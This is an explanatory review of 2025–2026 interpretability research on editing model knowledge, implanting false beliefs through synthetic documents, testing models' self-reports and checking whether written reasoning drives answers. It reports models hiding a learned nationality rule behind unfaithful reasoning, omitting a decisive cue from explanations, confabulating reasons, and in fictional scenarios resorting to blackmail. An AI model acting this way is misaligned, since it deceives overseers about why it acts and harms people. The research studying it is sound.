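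| All three forms, separate changes in different layers | 63.9% | 84.9% |
| Full method | 64.6% | 87.6% |

Most of the gain in consistency comes from editing all three forms, since consistency was already 82.5% when all three were edited in the same layers. Editing them in different layers helps mainly with numerical examples, where the score rises from 50.6% to 63.9%. Llama-3-8B gained less, with the full method reaching only 45.9% consistency, compared with 12.4% for MEMIT.

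The researchers edited every form directly, so high consistency here doesn't show that a change spread from one form to another. MEMIT's 19.6% is better evidence about spread, and it suggests that editing one form seldom carries over to the others. A stronger test would be to leave one form out of the edit and then question the model about it. The full method also scored only 52.1% on the standard control for unrelated knowledge, slightly above MEMIT's 46.3%.

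### Training a model on documents about a false claim

Fine-tuning on varied documents can have much wider effects than editing one statement. Slocum and colleagues used synthetic document fine-tuning to implant the claim that cakes normally bake at 450°F. In this method, another model writes a detailed description of a world where the claim is true, then produces news articles, textbook passages and other documents that fit this world. They found that this variety helped the trained model apply the claim more widely than training on paraphrases did. Including ordinary web pages in the training data and putting a marker at the start of each synthetic document helped keep the model from mentioning the claim in answers to unrelated questions.

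Slocum and colleagues tested 24 claims of varying plausibility. Some questions never mentioned the claim but depended on it through several steps. For example, they asked models to estimate a bakery's equipment maintenance budget, which depends on how long the ovens last, which in turn depends on how hot they run. As with the code for a smart oven, prompted and trained models usually used the claim, and models with edited weights mostly didn't.

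The researchers challenged the models by telling them that they had learned something false, asking them to find errors in a text that assumed the claim, and having another model argue against them over four turns. Prompted models often gave up the claim, while trained models usually kept it. The exceptions were mainly claims that contradict basic knowledge. With one such claim, that gravity follows an inverse cube law, a trained model's answers depended on the type of question. It used the law in physics problems but could identify it as false when asked to criticise a text.

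The training documents may state some of the consequences that follow-up questions ask about, because the description they are based on includes possible implications of the claim. The model could then repeat a consequence without working it out from the claim. To test for inference, researchers would have to keep chosen consequences out of every document and ask about those. Slocum and colleagues reduce the problem by including practical tasks, such as programming an oven, that look very different from the training documents.

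### When the false claim is in the prompt

In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) tried to get the effects of document training without training a new model for each claim. They trained one model on documents about many false claims, putting each document's claim in a tag before the text. They then put an unfamiliar claim in the tag and asked the model questions about it.

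One claim was that New York City is the capital of Canada and lies in the Himalayas. Follow-up questions covered a travel itinerary for Canada's capital, that capital's elevation, and the highest national capital in North America. Another was about which ferries offer the best view of New York's skyline from the Atlantic. A model that accepted the claim would have to reject the premise that the city can be seen from the Atlantic.

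The researchers counted an answer as belief only if it followed the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the belief rate rose from 0.09 in the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000. On questions about indirect consequences, the model often came close to one trained specifically on the claim, but it abandoned the claim more easily when a user insisted it was wrong.

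Consistency alone would have been misleading about a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B. After training on at least 1,000 claims, it followed new claims about 90% of the time, but it followed them without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time. It mostly followed the tag openly rather than treating the claim as something it already knew.

Sutradhar and Roger could reduce these citations by rewarding answers that didn't mention the prompt. But they acknowledge that this may teach a model to stop mentioning its source without strengthening its belief in the claim. So they also looked for words such as "false" and "wrong" in a lens's readout of the activations. These words were much less prominent in the trained Qwen3-8B than in the original model given the same claim, which suggests that the trained model was not internally marking the claim as false.

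As a control, the researchers asked whether various things, such as Hogwarts, were real or fictional. The models trained on a single claim each became much worse at telling real things from fictional ones, while the model trained on many tagged claims kept most of this ability. Three general knowledge and reasoning benchmarks showed no clear damage to either kind of model, so they would not have revealed the problem.

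### Why consistent answers don't locate the cause

In the zarn test, six of the eight answers should change. A model choosing at random between two options for each would get all six right about once in 64 attempts. Getting all six right also rules out more specific explanations, such as the edit pushing the model towards one colour or working for only one wording. If the control answers also stay the same, the results are strong evidence that the edit changed the rule for more than one question.

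But the answers don't show how the edit changed them. They may all depend on one representation of the rule, or the edit may have altered several copies at once, as in the experiment with formulas, descriptions and examples. A model that reads the new rule from its prompt could also give the same answers. Even if an edit at one location changes every answer, that location may only pass on information that the model normally computes elsewhere.

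To trace how the edit affects each answer, an experimenter can keep the edit in place, restore the original activation at one later location, and ask the questions again. Suppose that restoring a middle-layer activation at the number 9 brings back the original answers about its colour, box and collection day, while 25 stays red. That location probably carries information about 9 that all three answers use. If only the colour returns to "red", the model must be getting the information about the box and the day by another route.

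## Can the model's own later account be trusted?

Once a model has answered that 9 is red, an experimenter can ask it which rule it applied. This is a retrospective question, meaning one about what the model chose, believed or applied earlier. Asking is much easier than patching activations, and outsiders can do it with models whose activations they can't see.

Suppose the model replies that it checked whether 9 is a multiple of 3. The reply may be accurate. It may also depend on an internal state that represents the check, so that changing the state would change the reply. And that state may have caused the original answer, "red". Experimenters have to test these three claims separately. Accuracy alone is weak evidence when the prompt states the rule, because the model can read "multiples of 3" there when it answers the retrospective question.

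### A secret choice that keeps changing

In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tracked a model's choice over time by asking about it afterwards. In their guessing game, one model sees ten numbers or ten named things, secretly picks one, and answers yes-or-no questions from a second model that tries to guess it. After each turn, the researchers asked the first model, in a separate branch of the conversation, for the index of the item it had picked.

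The main measure is the drift rate, the number of times the reported target changed divided by the number of turns. The table shows this rate for models answering without written reasoning.

| Model | Guessing numbers | Guessing things |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43% | 23% |
| Seed-1.6 | 17% | 11% |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38% | 38% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100% | 12% |

In nearly every game, the reported target changed at least once. Random sampling doesn't explain this, because the models always gave their most probable reply. But a judge model found no contradictions in GPT-4o's visible answers in any game. Newer models have replaced all four, but such a result is equally hard to interpret for any model.

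Luo and colleagues conclude that the models' internal goals drift. They fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B to keep its later reports close to its first, which lowered its drift rate from 37% to 14%, but the judge still found a contradiction in every game. If the reports and the yes-or-no answers both came from one stored target, steadier reports should have come with more consistent answers.

### When did the model choose?

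Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, objects that the model may not have made an earlier choice that could drift. The retrospective question adds text to the conversation, and the model computes its reply from the longer text, so it may make the choice only when it replies. Shkolnikov uses the term "deferred commitment" for the mistake of treating such a reply as evidence of an earlier choice.

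Imagine asking a model to choose a number from 1 to 10 secretly and to reply only "DONE". Call the conversation up to that point $t$ and the later question about the number $q$. The model's weights are fixed, so its state after "DONE" depends only on $t$, and the probability that it then names 7 is

$$P(7 \mid t, q)$$

Both $t$ and $q$ are the same in every run, so this probability is too. Suppose it is 40%, and the probability of 3 is 20%. If one run ends with 7 and another with 3, they differ only in the random draw that picked the last word. The two runs were identical until that draw, so the first can't have contained a secret 7 while the second contained a secret 3.

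The argument rules out secret choices that differ between runs, but the model could still choose the same number every time. It could even make a choice that has no effect on its answer, by encoding 7 after "DONE" and then not using it when answering the question.

Shkolnikov tried the game on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B with ten numbered options. When the models were told to choose secretly, their replies were spread across all ten. When the prompt contained the sentence "Your secret choice for this game is index 8", they put about 99.9% of the probability on 8. Shkolnikov also used random sampling to pick an option and wrote it into the conversation. The models' later replies matched it about 99% of the time. Asking repeatedly, as Luo and colleagues had done, produced similar drift when the prompt contained no choice, but almost none when it contained one.

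The models also gave reasons for options that sampling had picked, although no reason had led to the choice.

The two papers disagree more about how to describe the results than about the results themselves, since Luo and colleagues also found that stating the target in the conversation prevents the drift. Shkolnikov takes the stable replies to show that the models can retain a hidden choice when one exists. But the choice was hidden only from the other player. The model could reread it in its own prompt at any time, so this condition tests reading more than memory.

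### Evidence of an earlier choice

The experimenter could look for a choice without relying on a single report by asking several questions in separate branches, as with the zarn questions. After "DONE", the experimenter could ask whether the number is odd, whether it is above 5, and what it is. If the model had settled on 7, the answers should all fit 7. A model that makes up each answer when asked might reply "odd", "no" and "8".

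Before asking any question, an experimenter could also patch activations from a conversation that specifies 8 into one that specifies nothing. If the answers in every branch then fit 8, the model can draw on a stored choice when it answers later questions. This would show where to look for a stored choice and how it affects answers, but not that the model forms one unprompted.

Some tasks do leave measurable signs of an early preference. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Does a Language Model Commit?*, asked Qwen3-4B to work through a problem, such as whether the sum of four numbers is even, and to give its verdict last. At each token before the verdict, they compared the probabilities of two possible endings:

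$$\delta = \log P(\text{yes}) - \log P(\text{no})$$

Zhang and colleagues dated the commitment to the first point at which $\delta$ was at least 2 in favour of the eventual answer, or about 88% to 12%, and its sign didn't change afterwards. The commitment came an average of 17 to 31 tokens before the verdict, and it also preceded some wrong verdicts. Steering the activations shifted $\delta$ but didn't reliably change the answer, so they don't claim to have found what controls the answer.

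A model can also narrow down its topic before writing anything. In *From Simulation to Enaction*, G. and Lindsey (2026) sampled 50 replies from Llama-3.1-70B to each of eight open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it is interesting. The version trained as an assistant concentrated on far fewer topics than the original pretrained model. Unlike the secret number, the topic of such a reply is partly settled in advance, so a later report about what was settled could be correct.

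### Making a model claim a word it didn't choose

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), Lindsey, a researcher at Anthropic, used interventions to test what such a report depends on. Lindsey showed Claude models a sentence and asked for the word that came to mind, but wrote the model's reply for it, using an unrelated word such as "bread". In the next turn, Lindsey asked whether the model had meant to say that or it was an accident. The models usually replied that it was an accident.

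Lindsey then repeated the test, but added a steering vector for "bread" to the activations at the original sentence, before the word appeared. Claude Opus 4.1 now sometimes replied that it had meant to say "bread" and invented a reason why the word had come to mind. Across 50 pairs of sentences and words, adding the word's vector slightly over halfway through the network made the model less likely to call the word an accident. The effect was strongest in Opus 4 and 4.1. Adding a vector for a different word didn't have the same effect, and neither did adding the right vector only at the later question.

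The model's reply therefore depended on its earlier activations. But the reply was false, because the experimenter had chosen the word and the injected state had played no part in producing that word. A report can depend on the kind of state it describes and still be wrong about what caused the output.

The experiment doesn't show that the model remembers an intention. The vector may make "bread" seem a natural response to the sentence, and the model may not infer that it would probably have said "bread" until it is asked. Lindsey acknowledges a range of possibilities between looking up an earlier intention and recomputing the response from the text.

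G. and Lindsey ran a version without artificial vectors. They told Llama-3.1-70B to answer a request and then report whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. After the answer was complete, they swapped the keys and values stored for the user's request with those from a different request. For example, the model might have been asked for any food and written about pizza. Swapping in the keys and values from "Describe haggis" could make it wrongly report that someone else had started its answer. This worked in all eight subject areas for some choice of when to begin swapping.

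The reverse swap also worked. In the five areas where the model reliably noticed a planted beginning, it gave "prefilled" a probability of 56% to 99%. When the researchers swapped in a request that matched the planted text, that probability fell below 1% in four areas and to 16% in the fifth.

These swaps work even just before the verdict, so the model apparently makes the comparison only when it needs to report. That fits Shkolnikov's point about timing, but the comparison still uses information stored before the answer. G. and Lindsey interpret this information as the model's intended topic. A simpler possibility is that the swap changes which request the model compares its answer with. An answer about pizza doesn't fit a request to describe haggis, and a model could detect that without having stored any intention.

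### Noticing an injection or noticing something odd

Lindsey also asked models directly whether they detected an injected "thought", after explaining that researchers might add one. An answer counted as a success only if the model reported an injection before mentioning the concept and then named the concept correctly. At the best layer and strength, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time. In 100 trials without an injection, none of the publicly released models reported one. Injecting the vectors didn't make Opus 4.1 answer "yes" more often to unrelated questions, which is evidence against a general push towards agreement.

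Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, point out that in these trials an injection and an unusual internal state always occur together. They separated the two by adding trials in which the prompt told the model it was obsessed with a concept, but its activations were not altered. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen3-32B had roughly reproduced Lindsey's result, but they often labeled the prompt-only trials as injections too. When given "the text was manipulated" as a third option, neither model could reliably tell the two kinds of trial apart. Singh and colleagues conclude that the original test doesn't distinguish awareness of an injection from sensitivity to anything irregular.

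Other work from 2026 supports part of this account. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found that large open models could detect that something was wrong even when they couldn't reliably identify the injected concept and made one up instead. Macar, Yang and colleagues, including Lindsey, found moderate detection rates with no false positives across varied prompts in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*. They traced detection to many MLP components rather than a single direction. Detection improved by about 50% when they removed the directions that lead a model to refuse requests, so a failure to report an injection may partly reflect how the model has learned to respond.

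The wording of the prompt can matter even more. In *Latent Introspection* (2026), researchers injected a concept earlier in the conversation and asked the model about it afterwards. By default, the injection hardly changed the answers, but when the prompt included a document explaining how a model might access such information, the model identified 39.9% of injections, with 0.8% false positives. A model's "no" when asked about an earlier injection is therefore weak evidence that the information is unavailable to it.

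For stronger tests, *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) recommends combining several controls, including a sham intervention, a random change with an equally large effect on the model, and an observer that sees only the model's visible output. If the observer can make the same report, the model could have made it without using any private information.

### Accurate choices before accurate reports

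A model trained on a rule that its prompt doesn't state can't report the rule by rereading it. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, used this to study when accurate reports emerge. They invented preferences for 100 fictional characters, such as how much Gregor Samsa cares about the noise and price of a washing machine. Each character values an option $x$ by

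$$U(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{5} p_i \, \frac{x_i - a_i^{\min}}{a_i^{\max} - a_i^{\min}}$$

Here $x_i$ is the option's value on attribute $i$, the fraction rescales it to between 0 and 1, and $p_i$ is a random weight. The researchers trained Qwen3-32B only to choose between pairs of options on each character's behalf, never to describe the weights.

Researchers measured the model's actual preferences by finding the attribute weights that best fitted its choices. In separate conversations, they asked it to rate how heavily it had weighted each attribute. Its choices became accurate before its ratings did.

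| Training step | Choices against the true weights (correlation) | Reports against the model's own choices (correlation) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

Smaller Qwen3 models, up to 14 billion parameters, learned to choose almost as well but never learned to report their weights accurately. Gemma 4 31B's reports also became accurate, but without the same delay. When the researchers let Qwen3-32B reason in writing before answering, its reports stayed fairly accurate throughout training.

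Atkinson and colleagues suspected that reports become accurate once the preferences are stored early enough for later layers to put them into words. They removed the trained changes layer by layer and found that the preferences sat five or six layers earlier at training step 3,000 than at step 1,000. They then trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of Qwen3-14B's 40 layers, and its reports became much more accurate than when they trained all 40. Feng and colleagues found a similar constraint for facts stored in late layers.

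### Do the choice and the report share a cause?

Accurate reports could still come from a separate process that happens to give the right weights. To test this, Atkinson and colleagues trained 32 pairs of small add-ons, each on one new character. They built one add-on in each pair on the step-1,000 model and the other on the step-3,000 model. Both kinds chose well, but only those built on the step-3,000 model reported their weights accurately.

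The researchers estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to choosing and to reporting, then measured how similar the two patterns were. The average similarity was 0.34 for the models that reported accurately and 0.08 for the others, where 1 would mean identical patterns. In a more direct test, they switched on only the parts most important for one task and measured how much of the add-on's effect on the other task returned. The models that reported accurately needed 8 to 12 times fewer parts than the others to recover the same share of that effect.

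This is evidence that choices and reports share a cause. However, every accurate reporter was built on the later model and every inaccurate one on the earlier model, so some of the difference could come from the longer training. The two groups' scores also overlap too much to classify a single model. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that an accurate reporter with a low score may be a "correct confabulator", which gives the right account without drawing on the process it describes.

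### A cause that explanations leave out

*What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) tested how models explain a decision whose cause is known. Each multiple-choice question included a sentence saying that an expert had concluded that one of the wrong options was correct. In three models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked afterwards why they had chosen it, the models mentioned the cue in 0.4% to 6.4% of cases.

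The explanations don't mention the cue, but it could still have influenced them. Eftekharizadeh therefore kept the answer fixed and looked inside the model for signs that the cue influenced the explanation. Each promising result must beat a control that lacks the relevant information but is otherwise as similar as possible.

- Copying activations from the answering run into the explaining run moved the model's output by 0.194. But copying them from a run in which the cue named a different option moved it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect had nothing to do with which option the cue named.
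- A small set of components seemed to carry most of the cue's effect on the explanation. On other questions, its advantage over random components fell below the required level.
- A direction fitted to the activations could recover which option the cue had named almost perfectly. The remaining question was whether editing that direction changed the explanation.

For that last test, Eftekharizadeh fitted a second direction in the same way after scrambling the labels of the options. If $\theta$ is the effect of editing the real direction and $\theta_0$ the effect of editing the scrambled one, then

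$$R = \frac{|\theta_0|}{|\theta|}$$

is the share of the effect that a direction without the cue's identity can reproduce. The upper end of the 95% confidence interval for $R$ had to be below 0.5. In Llama-3.2-3B, the real direction clearly beat a random direction with similar geometry, which many researchers would have accepted. But the scrambled direction reproduced 61% to 76% of its effect, so it failed the stricter test. The effect was tiny anyway, at about 0.3% of what changing the cue itself would do.

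None of the three models passed. A fourth, Llama-3.2-1B, passed when Eftekharizadeh replaced the activation's value along the direction instead of erasing it. But the edits along the real direction were about three to twelve times as large as the control edits, which could explain the difference.

Eftekharizadeh interprets a failed test as "not established", never as "absent". That caution matters here because each edit changed one direction, at one position, in an early layer. The cue was still in the prompt, so later layers could access it directly while the model produced its explanation.

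### Testing a report about the zarn rule

These results suggest how to test a model's reply to "Which rule did you apply?" The earlier patch changes the definition of zarn from multiples of 3 to multiples of 5. If the experimenter first asks about 9 and the model answers "blue", the model could infer from its own answer that the rule can't be multiples of 3. The experimenter can avoid this by asking about 30, which is red under both rules, before asking which rule the model applied. Asking about 9 in a separate branch shows whether the patch affects the colours.

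| Colour of 9 | Rule reported after the answer about 30 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| blue | multiples of 5 | Both the colour and the report depend on the patched representation |
| blue | multiples of 3 | The colour depends on it, but the report comes from elsewhere, such as the text of the prompt |
| red | multiples of 5 | The report depends on it, but the colour does not |
| red | multiples of 3 | The patch missed what both depend on, or came too late |

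Even the first result does not show whether the model is describing the rule it used for 30 or the rule it represents when asked. To tell these apart, the experimenter can keep the patch in place only while the model answers about 30, then restore the original keys and values at the definition before asking about the rule. A model that describes its current rule should then reply "multiples of 3". If it replies "multiples of 5", the information must come from traces that the patched rule left at later positions, which a real memory of the decision would require.

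## Does a taught rule act through the written reasoning?

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer. Everything they write becomes part of the text they process next, so a model could apply a taught rule in words instead of working out the result internally. Asked about 9, for example, it might write "9 is a multiple of 3, so it is zarn" and choose the colour from that sentence. Experimenters can test this by rewriting the sentence, much as they alter activations. (An explanation given after the answer comes too late to affect it.)

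The question stays in the prompt while the model answers, however, so it can affect the answer by two routes:

$$\text{question} \rightarrow \text{written reasoning} \rightarrow \text{answer} \qquad\quad \text{question} \rightarrow \text{answer}$$

To distinguish them, the experimenter changes either the reasoning or the question and keeps the other fixed.

| Question | Written reasoning | Answer if it comes through the text | Answer if it comes directly from the question |
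|---|---|---|---|
| What colour is 9? | "The number is not a multiple of 3, so it is not zarn" (edited) | blue | red |
| What colour is 10? (edited) | "The number is a multiple of 3, so it is zarn" | red | blue |

This is causal mediation analysis again, with the text as the mediator instead of an attention head.

Without such a test, better answers are weak evidence that a model uses what it writes. *Learning Perception to Action Rules through Reinforcement Learning for Theory-of-Mind Reasoning* (Oh, Sagimbayeva and colleagues, 2026) describes models trained to write an if-then rule before answering questions about what story characters believe and do. The Qwen2.5 models averaged 74.2%, compared with 67.0% after similar training with free-form reasoning. But the training rewarded only the format and the final answer, and the researchers acknowledge that the models may not have used the rules.

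### Edits with only one correct consequence

Free-form reasoning is hard to edit cleanly because it often repeats itself and may not imply a definite answer. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) uses tasks in which a fixed rule turns a written intermediate result into the answer. In one task, the model traces a short program line by line. If the program adds 1 to its input to get $y$ and then doubles $y$, an input of 3 gives $y = 4$ and an output of 8. When the researchers change the trace to $y = 7$, the output should become 14, but a model that works directly from the program will still answer 8.

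The researchers put the edited version at the start of the model's reply and had the model write only the final answer. The table gives averages over twelve open models with 1.7 to 235 billion parameters.

| Task | Intermediate result | Answer matched it before the edit | Answer matched it after the edit | Matched both times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry answers | Checklist of points the student made | 63% | 58% | 46% |
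| Checking claims against evidence | Yes-or-no answers to smaller questions | 70% | 55% | 46% |
| Checking claims against a table | Query to run on the table | 29% | 48% | 22% |
| Predicting a program's output | Line-by-line trace | 46% | 30% | 23% |

Comparing matches before and after the edits is a fairer test than the drop from the "before" column to the last one, which Somov and colleagues emphasise. The last column requires a match both times, so its figure would probably be lower even if the edits had no effect. The before-and-after comparison shows a small difference in chemistry and a difference of about 15 points in fact-checking and programming. For tables, the match improved, but only to about the level of guessing between two verdicts.

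In the programming task, the largest model depended least on its trace. Qwen 3 235B matched its own trace 74% of the time and the edited one 17%, while the 1.7B version scored 26% on both. Somov and colleagues think that capable models compute the output directly from the program. Ignoring an edited trace isn't necessarily a mistake, since 8 is what the program outputs, but it does show that the answer didn't depend on the trace. In chemistry, where the grade is just the number of ticked items, the 235B model matched the checklist 83% of the time both before and after the edit.

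Somov and colleagues corrupted correct intermediate results and corrected wrong ones. Models generally followed the corruptions more often than the corrections, especially in chemistry and with tables, though the difference was small in fact-checking. The researchers conclude that an edit disrupts a good answer more easily than it repairs a bad one. However, the two kinds of edit were made on different questions. Corrections were made only on questions the model had got wrong, and the last step of those questions may also have been harder.

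*Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (2026) reports a different pattern for a model that controls a robot. Supplying the correct reasoning raised the success rate by 47.8 percentage points when the instruction was wrong, and corrupting the reasoning lowered it by 20.8 points when the instruction was right.

### Making models follow the edited text

Somov and colleagues tried three ways to make models depend more on the intermediate result. The simplest was telling them that someone might have altered it and that it should take priority over everything else. This had mixed effects. In fact-checking, the strongest version of the instruction raised the "both times" score from 50% to 76% for Qwen 3 32B but lowered it from 31% to 21% for Qwen 3 8B.

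Letting a separate program do the last step had a much larger effect. The model only had to pass its checklist, query or trace to the program, which computed the answer. In most cases, the gap between the "before" and "both times" scores fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues infer that models had often failed because the last calculation was hard for them. But the program also prevents a model from answering directly from the question, which they give as the reason for the improvement in the programming task. A high score in this setup may show only that the model can copy what it is given.

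The researchers also fine-tuned two models on pairs of answers in which one answer followed an edit and the other ignored it. Qwen 3 8B's "both times" score in chemistry rose from 52% to 73%. In fact-checking, its accuracy rose from 63% to 92%, but its "both times" score stayed at about 30%. A model can therefore become much better at a task without depending more on the steps it writes.

### A rule that the reasoning never names

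*Do models say what they learn?* (2025) used reinforcement learning, which makes rewarded outputs more likely, to train Qwen2.5-7B to recommend approving or rejecting loan applications. The rule was to approve every Canadian and reject every American, and the model learned it from the rewards alone. The model wrote its reasoning before each recommendation, but the rewards depended only on the format and the recommendation.

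After training, the model followed the rule on about 99.5% of 2,000 new applications, but it never gave nationality as a reason. It mentioned nationality in 43.9% of its responses, hardly more than the 42.8% before training, and usually only when summarising the application. Its reasoning still varied with nationality. In two applications that differed only in nationality, the applicant's expenses exceeded their income by $1,090. The model called this a minor concern for the Canadian and a sign of financial strain for the American.

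An explanation can also name the right factor and still be dishonest. When the hidden rule was to approve people who spent more than they earned, the model often discussed the difference between income and expenses. But it described deficits as insignificant and surpluses as too small to support a loan.

To test whether the nationality rule acted through the written reasoning or directly from the prompt, the researchers selected 1,200 responses that didn't mention nationality. They changed the applicant's nationality in the prompt, kept the reasoning fixed and had the model give its recommendation again. About 85% of the recommendations stayed the same. All of them should have changed if they depended only on the prompt, so most of the rule's effect came through the written reasoning.

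### A real cause or a convenient store?

In the comments on the post, one reader argued that this is mediation only in a weak sense. On this view, the model chooses a recommendation based on the nationality, writes a justification for it, and then reads the decision back from that text, because this is easier than ignoring several sentences to find one word in the prompt. The commenter expected this reliance on the text to disappear with longer or more varied training. One of the researchers agreed that the text stores the decision, but replied that the model could have learned to ignore it and had not. Another commenter pointed out that the reasoning often ends with something close to a verdict, which makes even 85% look low.

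The researcher then let the model add to the fixed reasoning, and 75% of recommendations stayed the same. When the model had to rewrite the second half, only about 37% did. The first half alone was therefore not enough to preserve most decisions, which suggests that the stored information builds up over the whole text.

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) found a similar build-up in *Thought Branches*. They gave a reasoning model multiple-choice questions with a hint, such as a statement that a professor favoured a wrong answer. They then took reasoning that had led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint, and pasted longer and longer openings of it into a prompt without the hint. The more they pasted, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, usually with no jump at any one sentence.

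Whether the decision comes before the reasoning may depend on the task. Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, interrupted OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b while it reasoned about where to move on a small grid and made it choose immediately. The probability of the move it eventually made averaged 35% in the first tenth of the reasoning and 92% in the last quarter. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling. When the text explicitly announced a choice, the preference had almost always settled earlier, by a median of 523 tokens. In this task, then, the model usually decided partway through its reasoning.

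In the loan dispute, both sides accept that the recommendation depends on the written reasoning. They disagree about how long this dependence would last, which could only be tested by further training. The written reasoning can contain the result of the nationality rule without containing the rule, so editing the reasoning has the same weakness as patching an activation near the end of the network.

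### Edits that the model corrects

An edited step often contradicts the rest of the text, and the model may react to the contradiction. *Schrödinger's CoT*, a Brown University study by Kang, Musker and colleagues (2026), examined this with gpt-oss-20b and sums of three-digit numbers. (CoT stands for "chain of thought", or written reasoning.) For 111 + 435, the reasoning included the steps "111 + 400 = 511, 511 + 30 = 541". Changing the second 511 to 611 should change the next result to 641.

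The model gave the result implied by the edit 39.3% of the time on average across five kinds of step, but only 21.1% of the time for the step shown here. When the researchers changed both copies of 511, it followed the edit every time. Similarly, the final answer followed an altered sum 99.2% of the time when they changed the last two mentions of the sum, but never when they changed only the last one. A single edit can therefore fail even though the model depends on the text, because another copy of the number still has the original value.

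Kang and colleagues also let the model continue freely after an edit and labelled 60 of the results by hand. In 73% of these, the model pointed out the error and corrected it, and in 3% it carried the error through to the end. In the rest, it reached the right answer by adding an odd extra step or simply stating the correct sum. They take these last cases as signs that the model was justifying an answer it already had.

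To test whether altering a number in the text changed how the model used that text, Kang and colleagues fixed the attention weights at values from other, unedited sums. The model then followed the edit 73.3% of the time, up from 21.1%. Weights from edited sums gave only 14.7%, so fixing the weights was not enough to produce the increase. The model also followed the altered number more often when they patched it into a middle layer instead of changing the text. They infer that early layers detect the inconsistency and that attention then shifts away from the altered number.

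If so, a model that ignores an edited step may still use the unedited one. Kang and colleagues conclude that experiments of this kind may not show what a model does without such edits. That may be too pessimistic, because their own test suggests that the usual attention weights carry information from the step to the next result. But the test combined those weights with altered text, which is also unnatural, and the sums were easy enough that the model may not have needed to write anything.

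Edits that the model might have written itself reduce the problem. Macar and colleagues used fictional scenarios in which models sometimes resorted to blackmail, and inserted sentences expressing doubt or ethical concerns into the models' reasoning. Handwritten sentences changed the outcome little, but sentences with the same meaning that the model had generated at that point had larger and more consistent effects. For the zarn rule, an experimenter could generate many samples of the model's reasoning about 9 and keep those in which it mistakenly writes that 9 is not a multiple of 3, but a capable model would rarely make that mistake.

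### Carries that probes can read but edits can't control

In *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, Dalton (2026) altered both activations and text as models did ordinary addition. The experiments compared three versions of Olmo 3 7B from successive stages of training. The first had learned from example answers, the second also from preferences between answers, and the third also from rewards for correct answers.

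Probes decoded the carries about equally well in the first and third versions, but attempts to change the carries mostly failed. An edit succeeded if it changed the digit in one column as a different carry would and left every other digit unchanged. Steering along the probes' directions did not succeed. Swapping a learned subspace succeeded for 1.6% of 64 pairs of sums in the first version and 12.5% in the third. Patching the activations of the eight tokens before the column's calculation never succeeded in 64 attempts, though the true success rate could be as high as 5.6%.

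Dalton suggests that the carry may be spread out or encoded in a form that these methods can't capture, or that the edits were in the wrong places. The model may instead have reread the carry in its own text, which the patch left unchanged.

Interventions on the text had clearer effects, at least in the third version. Blocking attention to a sentence that used a carry disrupted the answer about as much as blocking a random sentence. But also blocking the previous sentence, which usually stated the carry, disrupted the answer more than blocking a random pair. As in the Brown study, one copy of the information seems to make up for the loss of another. The larger block also affected other digits and sometimes prevented the model from finishing, so the missing carry may not explain the whole effect.

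Dalton also gave each version reasoning written by the others. Every version was most accurate when given the third version's reasoning. Later training therefore seems to have improved what the model wrote more than how it used the text. But the reasoning may already have contained the sum, in which case the other versions only had to copy it.

### What each kind of edit can show

Researchers can see exactly what a text edit changes, such as 511 to 611, but a direction in activation space may represent something other than what they think. Text edits can also replace long stretches of reasoning at once. When Okcu and colleagues gave gpt-oss-20b the beginning of its reasoning from a different decision, its choice of move tended to follow the transplanted text. Their activation edits gave them little control over the move, even when the edits targeted information that probes could read well.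 The transplanted text may already have favoured a move, so this comparison shows which edit controls the model better but doesn't show how the model normally chooses.

Changing the nationality in the prompt showed that the loan rule acted mostly through the written reasoning. But text edits can't directly alter computation that the model doesn't write down, so finding where the network turns "Canadian" into favourable reasoning would require intervening on its activations.

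Experimenters can also combine the two methods. Suppose they patch the definition of zarn from multiples of 3 to multiples of 5 before the model starts reasoning about 9. A model that uses the definition should now write that 9 is not zarn and answer "blue". They then repeat the patch but keep the original reasoning, which concluded that 9 is zarn. If the answer returns to "red", the definition affects the colour mainly through the text. If it stays "blue", the definition also affects the answer directly, or the model is responding to the mismatch between the text and the new definition. The reasoning they keep should stop before it names a colour, so that the model can't copy the answer from it.
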